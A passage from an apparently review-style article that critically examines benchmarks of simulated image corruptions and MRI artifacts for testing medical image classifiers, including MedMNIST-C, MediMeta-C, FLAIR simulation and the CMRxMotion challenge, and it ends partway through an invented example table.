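| Impulse noise | Black or white, at randomly chosen pixels | It affects more pixels |
| Blur | A weighted average of nearby pixels, in all directions for defocus or along a line for motion | The average covers a larger area |
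| Contrast | m + c(x - m), where m is the image's average value | c is further from 1 |
| Gamma correction | x to the power γ | γ is further from 1 |
| Pixelation | The value after shrinking the image and enlarging it again | The shrunken copy is smaller |

JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step of 10, a pattern of strength 12 rounds to 1 and is decoded as 10, but with a step of 40 it rounds to 0 and disappears. The steps are usually larger for fine patterns, so compression tends to remove small details first.

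Lowering the contrast mostly preserves the information in an image, but blur and compression can destroy it. Suppose a lesion has a value of 0.40 and the tissue around it 0.45. Lowering the contrast with c = 0.2 shrinks the difference from 0.05 to 0.01. In a file with 256 grey levels, the two are still two or three levels apart, so stretching the contrast would make the lesion visible again. If blur or compression merges the lesion with its surroundings, stretching the contrast won't recover it.

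### MedMNIST-C

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) adapted ImageNet-C to medicine by corrupting the test images of 12 public datasets that cover nine types of imaging. Earlier benchmarks covered skin, pathology and blood-cell images separately and scored models in different ways.

Di Salvo and colleagues applied JPEG compression and pixelation to every dataset, and chose the other corruptions from published descriptions of the artifacts in each type of image. The table covers 11 of the 12 datasets and omits the twelfth, which contains microscope images of tissue.

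| Images | Noise | Blur | Colour and brightness | Specific to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology, blood cells | None | Defocus, motion | Brightness, contrast, saturation | Stain deposits, air bubbles |
| Chest X-ray, abdominal CT | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Gaussian | Brightness, contrast | Gamma correction |
| Dermoscopy | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Defocus, motion, zoom | Brightness, contrast | Black corners, overlaid characters |
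| Retinal photographs | Gaussian, speckle | Defocus, motion | Lower brightness, lower contrast | None |
| Retinal OCT (cross-sections made with light) | Speckle | Defocus, motion | Lower contrast | None |
| Breast ultrasound | Speckle | Motion | Brightness, lower contrast | None |

The scores are calculated from balanced accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly within each class, averaged over the classes. If 90% of the images are healthy, a model that labels every image healthy has 90% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. Balanced error is 1 minus balanced accuracy.

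Write E(s) for a model's balanced error at severity s, and A(s) for that of AlexNet, an early image network that serves as the reference. For each corruption, with sums over the five severity levels:

- balanced error score, BE = sum of E(s) / sum of A(s)
- relative balanced error, rBE = sum of [E(s) - E(clean)] / sum of [A(s) - A(clean)]

BE compares a model's total error on corrupted images with AlexNet's, and rBE compares how much the corruption added to each model's error. Both are percentages averaged over corruptions and datasets, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

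In an invented example, AlexNet's error is 20% on clean images and 22%, 25%, 30%, 38% and 45% at the five levels of corruption. A second network's error is 15% on clean images and 17%, 22%, 29%, 38% and 44% at the same levels. The errors on corrupted images total 160 for AlexNet and 150 for the second network, so the second network's BE is 94. Its rBE is 125 because corruption added 75 points to its errors and 60 to AlexNet's. The second network therefore loses more of its original accuracy, although its error is never higher than AlexNet's.

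### Averages of ratios

Di Salvo and colleagues trained five networks on clean images, each three times with different seeds. The fourth and fifth columns here come from their average balanced accuracies.

| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Points lost | Loss relative to AlexNet's | Published rBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 15.8 | 100 | 100.0 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 19.2 | 122 | 166.1 |
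| DenseNet121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 20.4 | 129 | 148.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 14.6 | 92 | 114.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 6.9 | 44 | 59.9 |

The last two columns differ because the published score averages the ratios for each corruption, while the column beside it divides a network's average loss by AlexNet's. Suppose AlexNet loses 2 points under JPEG compression and another network loses 6, and both lose 30 under motion blur. The two ratios are 300% and 100%, which average 200%. But the other network lost 18 points on average and AlexNet lost 16, a ratio of 113%. A corruption that barely affects AlexNet can therefore dominate the published score, and if AlexNet loses nothing, the ratio is undefined.

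The choice of calculation matters for three of the networks. Di Salvo and colleagues describe VGG16's performance drop as severe, but on average VGG16 lost slightly fewer points than AlexNet. They call ResNet50 the least robust, although DenseNet121 lost more points. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, has a clear advantage by either calculation.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also makes it hard to tell which corruptions do the most harm. According to Di Salvo and colleagues, the task-specific corruptions had the least effect on ResNet50, DenseNet121 and ViT-B/16. The networks' BE scores on these corruptions were 95, 78 and 71, but this shows only that they made fewer errors than AlexNet, which may have done badly on those images. ViT-B/16 scored even lower on noise, at 50.

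*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how often a network classifies MedMNIST's pathology images correctly under random corruptions. ResNet-18 was right on 90.7% of clean images, but only 77.0% with altered colour saturation, 66.0% with defocus and 40.2% with motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but hardly better with motion blur, at 40.7%.

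On equivalent scores, ResNet50 made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on ImageNet-C but about a third more on MedMNIST-C. A good score on ImageNet-C's everyday photographs is therefore a poor guide to how a network will handle corrupted medical images. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that the smaller medical training sets may explain the reversal.

### Practising on the test

Di Salvo and colleagues also used their corruptions as data augmentation. During training, a ResNet18 received each image either unchanged or with one random corruption at a random strength. One version of the training included every corruption in the test, while the other excluded the family being tested (digital, noise, blur, colour or task-specific). They compared both with RandAugment, a generic method that changes properties such as contrast, brightness and sharpness.

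The table gives the AUC on corrupted images, multiplied by 100, and the gain from each method.

| Images | No augmentation | RandAugment | Other corruption families | All, including those tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 70.8 | +3.2 | +3.2 | +8.5 |
| Dermoscopy | 78.1 | +4.1 | +6.8 | +16.3 |
| Pathology | 92.5 | +4.3 | +3.2 | +7.2 |
| Average of 12 datasets | 84.1 | +3.9 | +4.0 | +9.2 |

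Excluding the tested family of corruptions from training reduced the average gain from 9.2 points to 4.0, so most of the gain came from training on the same family used in the test. With that family excluded, the medical corruptions did about as well as RandAugment, beating it on five datasets, losing on six and tying on one. Di Salvo and colleagues conclude that augmentation should draw on medical knowledge, but these results give that conclusion little support outside dermoscopy and a few other datasets. Even the 4.0-point gain may overstate the benefit on unseen corruptions, because pixelation and blur belong to different families but both remove fine detail.

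Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, had found a stronger version of the same effect with handwritten digits. Their network averaged 91.2% accuracy across 15 corruptions. Further training on a pool of 31 corruptions, excluding the one being tested, raised the average only to 92.6%, whereas training on the tested corruption itself raised it to 99.2%.

It can still be sensible for a hospital to train a model on simulated blur if its new camera is known to produce that kind of blur. But a high score on the simulated blur would be expected after such training, so the hospital would need real photographs from the camera to confirm that the training had worked.

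### Graded changes at a fixed threshold

Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, increased and decreased the brightness, contrast, gamma and sharpness of images, and also blurred them. They used six severity levels and tested four networks on chest X-rays and skin lesion images. Performance changed steadily with severity, so they present results for one moderate level in each direction. The AUC mostly remained stable, but at a fixed threshold the true and false positive rates shifted, as they did between real mammography machines.

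Islam and colleagues also compared a DenseNet with a vision transformer. On unaltered X-rays from the training source, both had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.89 in every patient group for each of the two labels examined. When the images were altered, the transformer's true and false positive rates were much steadier than the DenseNet's. When the transformer was retrained without first learning from ImageNet photographs, its AUC on unaltered images barely changed, at 0.86 to 0.88, but its true and false positive rates lost much of their steadiness. Pretraining may therefore have mattered more than the type of network.

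Adding gamma, contrast and brightness changes to the training made the DenseNet more stable against those same changes, so the model was again tested on changes it had trained on. On skin lesions the transformer was also the more stable network, but the two were not evenly matched, because the transformer started with a higher AUC (0.82 to 0.86, compared with 0.70 to 0.80).

### Vision-language models

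Vision-language models take both images and text, and some can classify an image without further training, by comparing it with written descriptions such as "a photo of a normal retina". *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) tested several of these models with MedMNIST-C and with a new benchmark, MediMeta-C. MediMeta-C applies the same seven corruptions at five severity levels to five datasets, giving 175 test sets. Its corruption error resembles BE but uses ordinary accuracy and divides by the errors of CLIP, a general model trained on 400 million captioned images.

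Ordinary accuracy gave a misleading result on MedMNIST-C's breast ultrasound images, where UniMedCLIP had the best corruption error of the five models. Its accuracy was 73.08%, or 114 of the 156 test images, both on clean images and under every corruption. The simplest explanation is that the model gave every image the same label, whether or not the image was corrupted. In that case, its balanced accuracy would have been 50%.

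The same problem probably affects the retinal photographs in MediMeta-C. Imam and colleagues found all the models relatively resilient on these images and suggest that the visible anatomy helps. But several models scored close to 79.06% under most corruptions, while BioMedCLIP scored 20.94% on clean images and under most corruptions. These two figures add up to 100%, as they would if some models gave almost every retina one label, normal or abnormal, and BioMedCLIP gave almost every retina the other.

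Imam and colleagues also fine-tuned BioMedCLIP on a tenth of the clean training images and called the result RobustMedCLIP. When classifying blood cells into eight types, it was 80.1% accurate on clean images and 42.7% accurate on corrupted ones, while CLIP scored about 18% on both. RobustMedCLIP was therefore much more accurate than CLIP on corrupted images, despite its 37-point drop. Its low corruption error reflects how much it learned about blood cells at least as much as any resistance to corruption.

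Later studies gave the models other tasks. *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, 2025) tested disease detection, and *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) also added noise to the wording of the questions. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 40 corruptions, 28 of them specific to particular types of imaging, and had five models answer questions about the images. Gemini-2.5-flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points on corrupted ones. GPT-4o-mini fell from 50.0% to about 44%, so it was more accurate than Gemini on corrupted images. Both models were about a year old or more by then, and newer ones may behave differently.

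Gemini's 36-point loss is also hard to reconcile with Cui and colleagues' statement that the most harmful corruptions for this task reduce performance by around 8 points. The other four models each lost at least 3.1 points, so the average across all five would be above 8. The two figures may cover different models or severity levels.

Cui and colleagues found that, on outlining tasks, models fine-tuned with LoRA lost almost twice as much accuracy under corruption as models retrained in full. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. RobustMedCLIP also used LoRA, but Imam and colleagues compared it with models that had received no such tuning, and LoRA can improve on an untuned model while still being less robust than full retraining.

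Cui and colleagues also stress that 9 of the 15 most damaging corruptions in the outlining tests (60%) were specific to medical imaging. But 70% of the benchmark's 40 corruptions are specific to medical imaging, so they were not overrepresented among the most damaging, although the outlining tests used only some of the 40.

### What makes a corruption unrealistic

One problem is that the images are small. MedMNIST images come in four sizes, from 28 to 224 pixels across, according to *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification through a Benchmark Study* (2025). Di Salvo and colleagues used the largest size, which is still far smaller than most clinical images. A 45-degree retinal photograph covers roughly 13 mm of the retina, so at 224 pixels across, each pixel covers about 0.06 mm. Microaneurysms, often the earliest sign of diabetic retinopathy, can be that small or smaller,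 so reducing the image to this size may remove them before any corruption is added.

Shrinking an image also changes what a severity level means. Reducing a camera image from 2,240 pixels across to 224 averages each block of 100 pixels into one, which cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a tenth. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the small image is therefore like adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the original. No clinic would keep a photograph that noisy, because the noise would be as large as the whole range from black to white.

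Developers usually choose severity levels by judgement. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe theirs as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". In MedMNIST-C, the brightness setting rises from 1.1 at level 1 to 1.9 at level 5. If this number multiplies each pixel's value, level 5 turns every pixel above 53% of full brightness pure white.

Cui and colleagues replaced judgement with a similarity measure called SSIM, which is 1 when two images are identical. A search adjusts each corruption until SSIM is between 0.90 and 0.98 for level 1, and between 0.50 and 0.59 for level 5. This makes different corruptions more comparable, but SSIM does not measure whether signs of disease remain visible. A corruption could erase a lesion while changing only a patch of 20 by 20 pixels in an image 224 pixels across. Even if similarity in that patch fell to zero, the average over the image would be 0.992, milder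 than level 1. Shifting the whole image by a few pixels can lower SSIM far more while leaving every lesion visible.

The usual scores also give all five levels equal weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average performance over corruptions, weighted by how often they occur in the world, but nobody has measured those frequencies for most medical devices. The weights can change which model looks better. A model that loses 1, 3, 8, 20 and 40 points at the five levels has an average loss of 14.4 points, which is worse than a model that loses 8 at every level. But if a clinic retakes any photograph as bad as level 4 or 5, only the first three levels matter, and the first model is better, with an average loss of 4.

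A corruption should leave the correct label unchanged, but strong corruption can erase the signs of disease. If blur removes the only microaneurysm in a photograph, "no retinopathy" is a reasonable reading of the blurred image, but the benchmark counts it as an error. Mu and Gilmer checked their corrupted digits by eye, which anyone can do. Checking corrupted medical images requires specialists, and Di Salvo and colleagues do not report such a check. Without one, a 20-point drop in score could mean either that the model is fragile or that the corruption removed the signs needed for the diagnosis.

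Noise can also look like disease. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) had 16 vision-language models rate the quality of MediMeta-C images from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the average rating by 20.6%, and brightness changes by only 0.8%. But one model, InternVL-14B, rated mammograms 31.4% higher after impulse noise was added. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that models may mistake some noise for clinical features such as calcifications, which also appear as small bright specks. This explanation remains a guess, because the models rated image quality and made no diagnoses.

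Most of these benchmarks also leave out the device's own processing. In a camera or X-ray machine, noise enters at the sensor, and the manufacturer's software may then smooth it, sharpen edges and adjust the tones. Smoothing turns independent specks into soft blotches several pixels wide, and sharpening makes them stand out. A benchmark that adds noise to the finished picture reproduces neither effect. Islam and colleagues test sharpening, which a software upgrade could easily introduce, but MedMNIST-C doesn't include it. MedMNIST-C also applies one corruption at a time, whereas a new device may change sharpness, noise and contrast together.

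Some simulated changes suit only some types of device. Brightness varies freely between X-ray machines, but CT values are calibrated, so brightening a CT image imitates a different display setting more than a different scanner. MRI differs even more from photography because the scanner records spatial frequencies (k-space), so a few faulty measurements can leave a pattern across the whole image.

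## Simulated MRI artifacts

Each measurement an MRI scanner takes records the strength and position of one wave pattern of light and dark bands across the whole slice, not the brightness of a single point. The measurements form k-space, and a computer adds up the waves to make the picture. Measurements near the centre of k-space describe overall brightness and broad shapes, while those near the edge describe fine detail.

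For a single row of N pixels with values s(0) to s(N-1), the measurement at frequency k is

S(k) = Σ s(n) exp(-2πikn/N),

and the computer recovers each pixel with

s(n) = (1/N) Σ S(k) exp(2πikn/N).

Every pixel depends on every measurement, so a fault in k-space spreads over the whole image. Suppose a row has 256 pixels with an average brightness of 0.5, so S(0) is 128. If a burst of radio interference adds 12.8 to one other measurement, it adds a wave of height 12.8/256 = 0.05 to every pixel, and the row becomes striped. MRI specialists call this spike noise.

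In two dimensions, the scanner usually fills k-space line by line, so the patient can move between lines. In the one-dimensional formulas below, each value of k stands for one line.

### Motion, missing lines, uneven brightness and noise

Shifting an object by d pixels leaves the strength of each wave unchanged but moves its bands:

S'(k) = S(k) exp(-2πikd/N).

To simulate a sudden movement, a tester applies this factor only to the lines recorded after it. The artifact comes from combining lines recorded with the body in two positions; applying the factor to every line would only shift the image. Small movements mostly damage fine detail. In a row of 256 pixels, a one-pixel shift changes the phase of the wave at k = 1 by 1.4 degrees, but changes the phase of the finest wave by 180 degrees, which swaps its light and dark bands.

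Scanners often skip lines to save time. If a tester sets every odd-numbered line to zero, each S(k) is in effect multiplied by [1 + (-1)ᵏ]/2. But (-1)ᵏ is the motion factor for a shift of half the row, d = N/2. The result is the average of the original and a copy shifted by half the field of view, wrapping around at the edge:

s'(n) = [s(n) + s(n + N/2)]/2.

A row of eight pixels with the values 0, 4, 8, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 becomes 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, 2, 4, 2, which contains two copies of the original object, each half as bright.

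The same algebra explains the ghosts that breathing leaves in an image. If the body is in one position for the even lines and d pixels away for the odd ones, the result is

s'(n) = [s(n) + s(n - d)]/2 + [s(n + N/2) - s(n - d + N/2)]/2.

The first part shows two overlapping copies of the body, and the second is a ghost shifted by half the field of view. The ghost's two terms cancel in uniform tissue, so it consists mainly of edges. Slower periodic motion produces more ghosts, spaced closer together.

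A bias field is a gradual change in brightness across the image, caused partly by the scanner's receiver coils picking up nearby tissue more strongly. The tester can simulate it without k-space by multiplying the image by a smooth map b, so that s'(n) = b(n)s(n). The same tissue then looks darker on one side of the image than on the other.

Noise in MRI also differs from the Gaussian noise of the generic benchmarks. The scanner's signal has two components, each with its own noise, and most images show only the signal's overall size, or magnitude. For a true brightness A and two independent random errors ε₁ and ε₂ with standard deviation σ, the pixel's value is

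m = √[(A + ε₁)² + ε₂²].

Noisy MRI magnitudes follow a Rician distribution. A magnitude can't be negative, so noise turns black areas grey. With σ = 10, a region whose true value is 0 averages 12.5, while a region at 100 averages about 100.5. The noise reduces the contrast between them from 100 to 88, whereas ordinary Gaussian noise would leave it unchanged on average.

### Benchmarks built from these artifacts

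ROOD-MRI, a benchmark that Boone and colleagues published in 2023, tests how well models outline structures in corrupted MRI scans. Vaish, Meister and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on heart and prostate scans in *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations*. They altered the test images in 14 ways, each at five severity levels. Few studies have measured how severe such variations are in practice, so the researchers relied on the judgement of experienced MRI technicians to set the levels.

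The researchers tested nnU-Net, the self-configuring network that won the M&Ms challenge, with different kinds of augmentation. Its standard augmentations include rotation, blur, noise and contrast changes. They also tried two less natural methods. MixUp blends two training images and their outlines, and Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation (AFA) adds a random amount to one point in a training image's k-space.

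| Augmentation in training | Heart, original | Heart, corrupted | Prostate, original | Prostate, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 0.755 | 0.789 | 0.705 |
| Standard | 0.925 | 0.801 | 0.825 | 0.730 |
| Standard and MixUp | 0.924 | 0.842 | 0.832 | 0.758 |
| Standard and AFA | 0.920 | 0.850 | 0.826 | 0.760 |
| Standard, MixUp and AFA | 0.921 | 0.862 | 0.829 | 0.770 |

With standard augmentation, corruption lowered the heart model's Dice score by 0.124. Adding both methods reduced the drop to 0.059, and the improvement was larger at the higher severity levels.

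At least six of the 14 changes (rotation, scaling, smoothing, lower resolution and two contrast changes) have close counterparts in nnU-Net's standard augmentation, so Vaish and colleagues are right only in a narrow sense when they stress that the models never saw the changes in training. AFA, which they present as targeting no particular artifact, does almost exactly what spike noise does. It also helped against other artifacts, including ghosting and missing k-space lines, so its similarity to spike noise can't explain the whole gain.

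They then tested the models on real scans from other hospitals. On M&Ms heart scans, adding both methods to standard augmentation raised the score from 0.870 to 0.880, close to the 0.882 of a model trained on M&Ms data. This gain of 0.010 was much smaller than the 0.061 on simulated artifacts, partly because there was little left to gain. On outside prostate scans, the score rose from 0.705 to 0.732, still far below the 0.826 of a model trained on that collection. AFA did slightly better than MixUp on the simulated artifacts, but MixUp did better on the real scans in both tasks (0.880 against 0.874 for the heart, and 0.737 against 0.718 for the prostate). The outside scans also came from different patients, so artifacts were only one possible difficulty.

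*MID* (2026) proposes a measure of outline quality that needs no expert outlines of the new scans, and tests it on prostate images with simulated ghosting, Rician noise and motion at three severities. The prostate model takes two kinds of MRI image, and the test corrupts only one. This is plausible for motion, since a patient may lie still for one scan and move during the next. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) combines a corruption benchmark for brain tumours with a check of whether the model's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated.

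### Simulating different scanner settings

A correctly working scanner can also produce unfamiliar images if a hospital uses different timings. FLAIR is a type of brain scan that darkens the fluid around the brain so that multiple sclerosis lesions stand out as bright spots. In a FLAIR scan, the signal from a tissue is approximately

s = ρ × [1 - 2 exp(-TI/T1) + exp(-(TR - TE_last)/T1)] × exp(-TE/T2).

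The operator chooses three of these times. The inversion time TI is the wait after a preparatory radio pulse, the echo time TE is the delay before the scanner records the signal, and the repetition time TR is the interval between rounds. TE_last is the time of the last echo in a round. The other quantities are properties of the tissue. ρ reflects how much hydrogen it contains, T1 describes how slowly its magnetisation recovers, and T2 describes how slowly its signal fades.

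*Simulation of acquisition shifts in T2 weighted fluid-attenuated inversion recovery* (Posselt, Avci and colleagues, 2024) used this equation to simulate how real scans would look at new settings. The researchers estimated a T1 of 4,376 milliseconds for cerebrospinal fluid. With a repetition time of 9,000 milliseconds, the square bracket is then zero at an inversion time of about 2,480 milliseconds, which is why the fluid looks black at typical FLAIR settings. The echo time mostly affects contrast between tissues. The T2 estimates were 102 milliseconds for grey matter and 69 for white matter, so lengthening the echo time from 84 to 150 milliseconds raises the grey-to-white ratio of the equation's final factor from 1.5 to 2.0.

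The simulation works in four steps:

1. Estimate what fraction of each voxel is grey matter, white matter, fluid or lesion, using the FLAIR scan, a second type of scan and experts' outlines of the lesions.
2. Find values of T1 and T2 that reproduce the contrasts between tissues in the real scan.
3. Subtract the predicted tissue signal from the real scan. The remainder, called the texture map, contains noise, artifacts and everything else that the equation doesn't cover.
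4. Calculate each tissue's signal at the new settings, mix the signals according to the fractions, and add the texture map back.

To check the method, Posselt and colleagues scanned ten healthy volunteers with five combinations of settings. They used the middle combination to simulate the other four, which paired echo times of 84 and 150 milliseconds with inversion times of 2,200 and 2,900 milliseconds. In the simulated images, average brightness was off by 7% to 9% for grey matter, 12% to 19% for white matter, and 22% to 75% for fluid. Fluid is nearly black in these scans, so a small absolute error is a large percentage.

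A poor T2 estimate probably caused much of the error in white matter. The signal decay between the real scans implies a T2 of 94 milliseconds, but the estimate was 69. Using 69 would make simulated white matter about 14% too dark at the long echo time and 11% too bright at the short one. If the same error occurs in patients, the overly bright white matter would probably make lesions look too faint in scans simulated at short echo times. The volunteers had no lesions, so the check could not cover lesion contrast, which matters most to a model that finds lesions.

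Posselt and colleagues stress-tested two networks, nnU-Net and SegResNet, which they had trained on public scans with varied contrast. They took FLAIR scans of 20 people with multiple sclerosis and simulated each scan at 49 combinations of seven echo times and seven inversion times. At the original settings, the lesion F1 score was 0.61 for nnU-Net and 0.44 for SegResNet. The simulated versions of the original scans gave almost identical scores, but this is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate, because adding back the texture map approximately restores the original image.

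Both networks did worse as the contrast between lesions and white matter fell. A quadratic formula in TE and TI fitted the average scores closely (R² of 0.98 and 0.99). The published coefficients give these approximate F1 scores at the corners of the grid:

| Network and echo time | Inversion time 2,200 ms | Inversion time 2,900 ms |
|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, 84 ms | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| nnU-Net, 150 ms | 0.39 | 0.69 |
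| SegResNet, 84 ms | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| SegResNet, 150 ms | 0.32 | 0.47 |

Over the ranges tested, echo time and inversion time matter about equally for nnU-Net, and echo time matters only slightly more for SegResNet. Posselt and colleagues conclude that echo time has more influence because its coefficients are larger, but each coefficient gives the effect of one millisecond, and the inversion times span 700 milliseconds while the echo times span only 66. The calculated scores are rough. The formula gives nnU-Net 0.64 at the original settings, where it scored 0.61, and Posselt and colleagues describe the scores at both long-echo corners as high, which doesn't fit the calculated 0.39 well.

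The near-total failure at the shortest settings may never occur in a clinic. The researchers set the grid's limits at the shortest and longest times they found in the literature and in real scans, and hospitals may not combine the two shortest. A hospital could still decide the largest loss it would accept, use the fitted formula to find which settings are probably safe, and test the model on real scans only where the formula predicts a larger loss.

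### Real motion from volunteers' breathing

The 2022 CMRxMotion challenge tested models on real motion. *Extreme Cardiac MRI Analysis under Respiratory Motion* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Forty healthy volunteers each had four heart scans on one Siemens scanner in Shanghai. They held their breath as instructed for the first scan, held it for half the time in the second, breathed freely in the third and breathed heavily in the fourth. This is like paired acquisition, but the breathing changes instead of the device. The organisers took two three-dimensional images from each scan, one with the heart full and one with it contracted. Of the 320 images, they used 160 for training, 40 for validation and 120 for testing.

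Two radiologists rated the motion in each image as mild, intermediate or severe, where severe meant the image had questionable or no diagnostic value. In the first task, programs from ten teams predicted these ratings. The winner matched the radiologists on 72.5% of the test images. Its kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.63, and the other teams' kappas ranged from -0.08 to 0.55. Most programs recognised good images but often failed to identify severe motion. This limits their use during an examination, when a warning would let staff repeat a bad scan before the patient leaves.

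The second task was to outline the heart's chambers and muscle, as in M&Ms. Two teams tied for first place. One of them, UA-SVCC, had these results:

| Measure | Mild motion | Intermediate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, left ventricle | 0.946 | 0.932 | 0.918 |
| Dice, heart muscle | 0.878 | 0.869 | 0.831 |
| Dice, right ventricle | 0.931 | 0.913 | 0.873 |
| Average error, volume of full left ventricle (mL) | 4.5 | 5.8 | 9.6 |
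| Average error, volume of full right ventricle (mL) | 6.7 | 12.7 | 22.1 |
| Average error, left ejection fraction (points) | 3.1 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Average error, muscle mass (g) | 8.2 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

A modest fall in Dice score can accompany a large clinical error. The right ventricle's score fell by 0.058, while the error in its volume more than tripled. Wang and colleagues say that errors in ejection fraction, the share of its blood that a ventricle pumps out with each beat, also grew substantially. For the left ventricle, ejection fraction errors grew much less than volume errors, and were smaller with severe motion than with intermediate motion. One likely reason is that ejection fraction is a ratio, so it doesn't change if a program makes both the full and the contracted volume 10% too small.

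The results for severe motion are less certain than the others. Wang and colleagues say annotators outlined only images of diagnostic quality, yet the paper also gives scores for severe images, and it is unclear which reference outlines were used for those scores. The overall scores seem to exclude severe images. UA-SVCC's overall Dice score for the left ventricle, 0.939, is the midpoint of its mild and intermediate scores, and the same is true for the other two structures. The paper also reports that a human expert handled severe images better than the programs did. But the expert's average and root-mean-square volume errors on those images are identical, as they would be if they came from a single case.

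Several teams trained on simulated motion, so their results give a rough check on whether the simulations are useful. The winning team, UA-SVCC, imitated motion by blurring and sharpening its training images. Two other teams in the top five, Tewodrosw and OpenGTN, simulated it in k-space. OpenGTN shifted the image back and forth in a regular rhythm before converting it to k-space. From mild to severe motion, these two teams' Dice scores for the right ventricle fell by 0.037 and 0.034, while those of the other three top-five teams fell by 0.052 to 0.059. The pattern was weaker for the left ventricle and absent for the heart muscle. The teams used different networks and training data, so k-space simulation is only one possible explanation.

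Tewodrosw compared light, moderate and heavy augmentation. Moderate augmentation worked best, light helped less, and heavy distorted the images too much. Real images with graded motion can therefore help developers choose a severity level, a choice that ROOD-MRI and Vaish et al. had to leave to expert judgement.

CMRxMotion is limited to scans of healthy volunteers aged 19 to 48 on one scanner, and the volunteers breathed badly on purpose. People with heart failure may be unable to hold their breath, and their hearts also have different shapes and sizes.

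### What the simulations leave out

The motion formula moves the whole image rigidly within its own plane. Breathing also bends and squeezes the organs, and moves part of the heart out of the slice and other tissue into it. A simulation that uses only one slice can't reproduce the incoming tissue, and even the full stack may not contain it, because the CMRxMotion slices were 8 mm thick with 4 mm gaps.

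Missing lines also have a different effect on a modern scanner, which records with several receiver coils at once. In the eight-pixel example, each value in the folded row mixes two true values. A second coil with a different sensitivity gives a second equation for those two values, so the scanner's software can separate them and remove most of the shifted copy. The remaining error is mainly extra noise where the coils' sensitivities are too similar. A simulation that deletes lines from one finished image may therefore test a model on images with a doubled organ, which real accelerated scans would rarely contain.

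As in photography and X-ray, a simulation applied to the finished image skips the manufacturer's processing. In MRI, that processing may correct uneven brightness or compensate for movement, so a real bias field or motion artifact could be weaker than a simulated one.

Most simulations also start from magnitude images, because hospitals rarely keep the raw measurements. *Fast T2w/FLAIR MRI Acquisition by Optimal Sampling* (2021), a study of faster scanning, took this usual approach. It created k-space data by applying the Fourier transform to cropped and rescaled slices of 335 preprocessed brain scans. A magnitude image has no phase, so the simulated value at -k is always the complex conjugate of the value at k, and a computer could restore a missing line exactly from the opposite one. In real scanner data, the phase varies across the body and breaks this symmetry, so the opposite line gives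 only an approximate replacement.

Preprocessing can also remove the source of an artifact. Many public brain datasets, including the one in that study, come with the skull and scalp removed. Scalp fat is bright in many types of scan and can create strong ghosts across the brain when a patient moves, but a simulation that starts from an image without the scalp can't produce them. Developers could avoid several of these problems by applying the motion and noise formulas to raw data from every coil and then running the manufacturer's reconstruction, but they would need access to both.

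## Whether simulated corruptions predict failures on real devices

An unrealistic corruption can still be useful if the models that do badly on it also do badly on real unfamiliar devices. Benchmark developers often assume this. Di Salvo and colleagues present MedMNIST-C as a test of robustness to real-world artifacts and distribution shifts. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), which compares compact networks on corrupted medical images, calls this kind of robustness relevant to deployment. Checking the assumption requires results for the same models on both corrupted images and real images from unfamiliar devices.

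A corruption score might predict how much a model will lose on a new device, which of several models will do best there, or which patients' images the model will get wrong. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Suppose three models lose 10, 20 and 30 points under blur, but 1, 2 and 3 points on a new scanner. The blur test ranks the models correctly but overstates every loss tenfold. The test would help a hospital choose between the models, but not decide whether any of them is safe.

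Suppose a model misses 10 of 100 cancers on blurred images and 10 of the same 100 on images from a new scanner. The blur test correctly predicts how many cancers the model will miss on the scanner. But if the two sets of misses are unrelated, only about one cancer will be in both, so the hospital can't use the blur test to identify which patients need a second look.

### Correcting for ordinary accuracy

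Most of the evidence concerns the ranking of models, and the largest studies use everyday photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, including 38 simulated corruptions and several collections of new, unaltered photographs. One collection, ImageNetV2, came from repeating the procedure that produced the original ImageNet test set.

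Better networks tend to do better on everything. Their scores on corrupted images and on new photographs will therefore rise together, even if coping with blur has nothing to do with coping with new photographs. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues defined a model's effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy on the new images - β(ordinary accuracy),

where β is the accuracy that a typical model with the same ordinary accuracy would reach on the new images. They estimated β by fitting a line to 78 networks trained without any special effort to make them robust. A positive ρ means that a model does better on the new images than its ordinary accuracy would suggest.

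An invented example with five models shows why the correction matters. All the scores are percentages.

| Model | Ordinary test | Corrupted images | Unseen scanner | Corrupted, relative to line | Scanner, relative to line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 52 | 59 | +2 | -1 |
| B | 75 | 54 | 67 | -1 | +2 |
| C | 80 | 58 | 70 | -2 | 0 |
| D | 85 | 64 | 73 | -1 | -2 |
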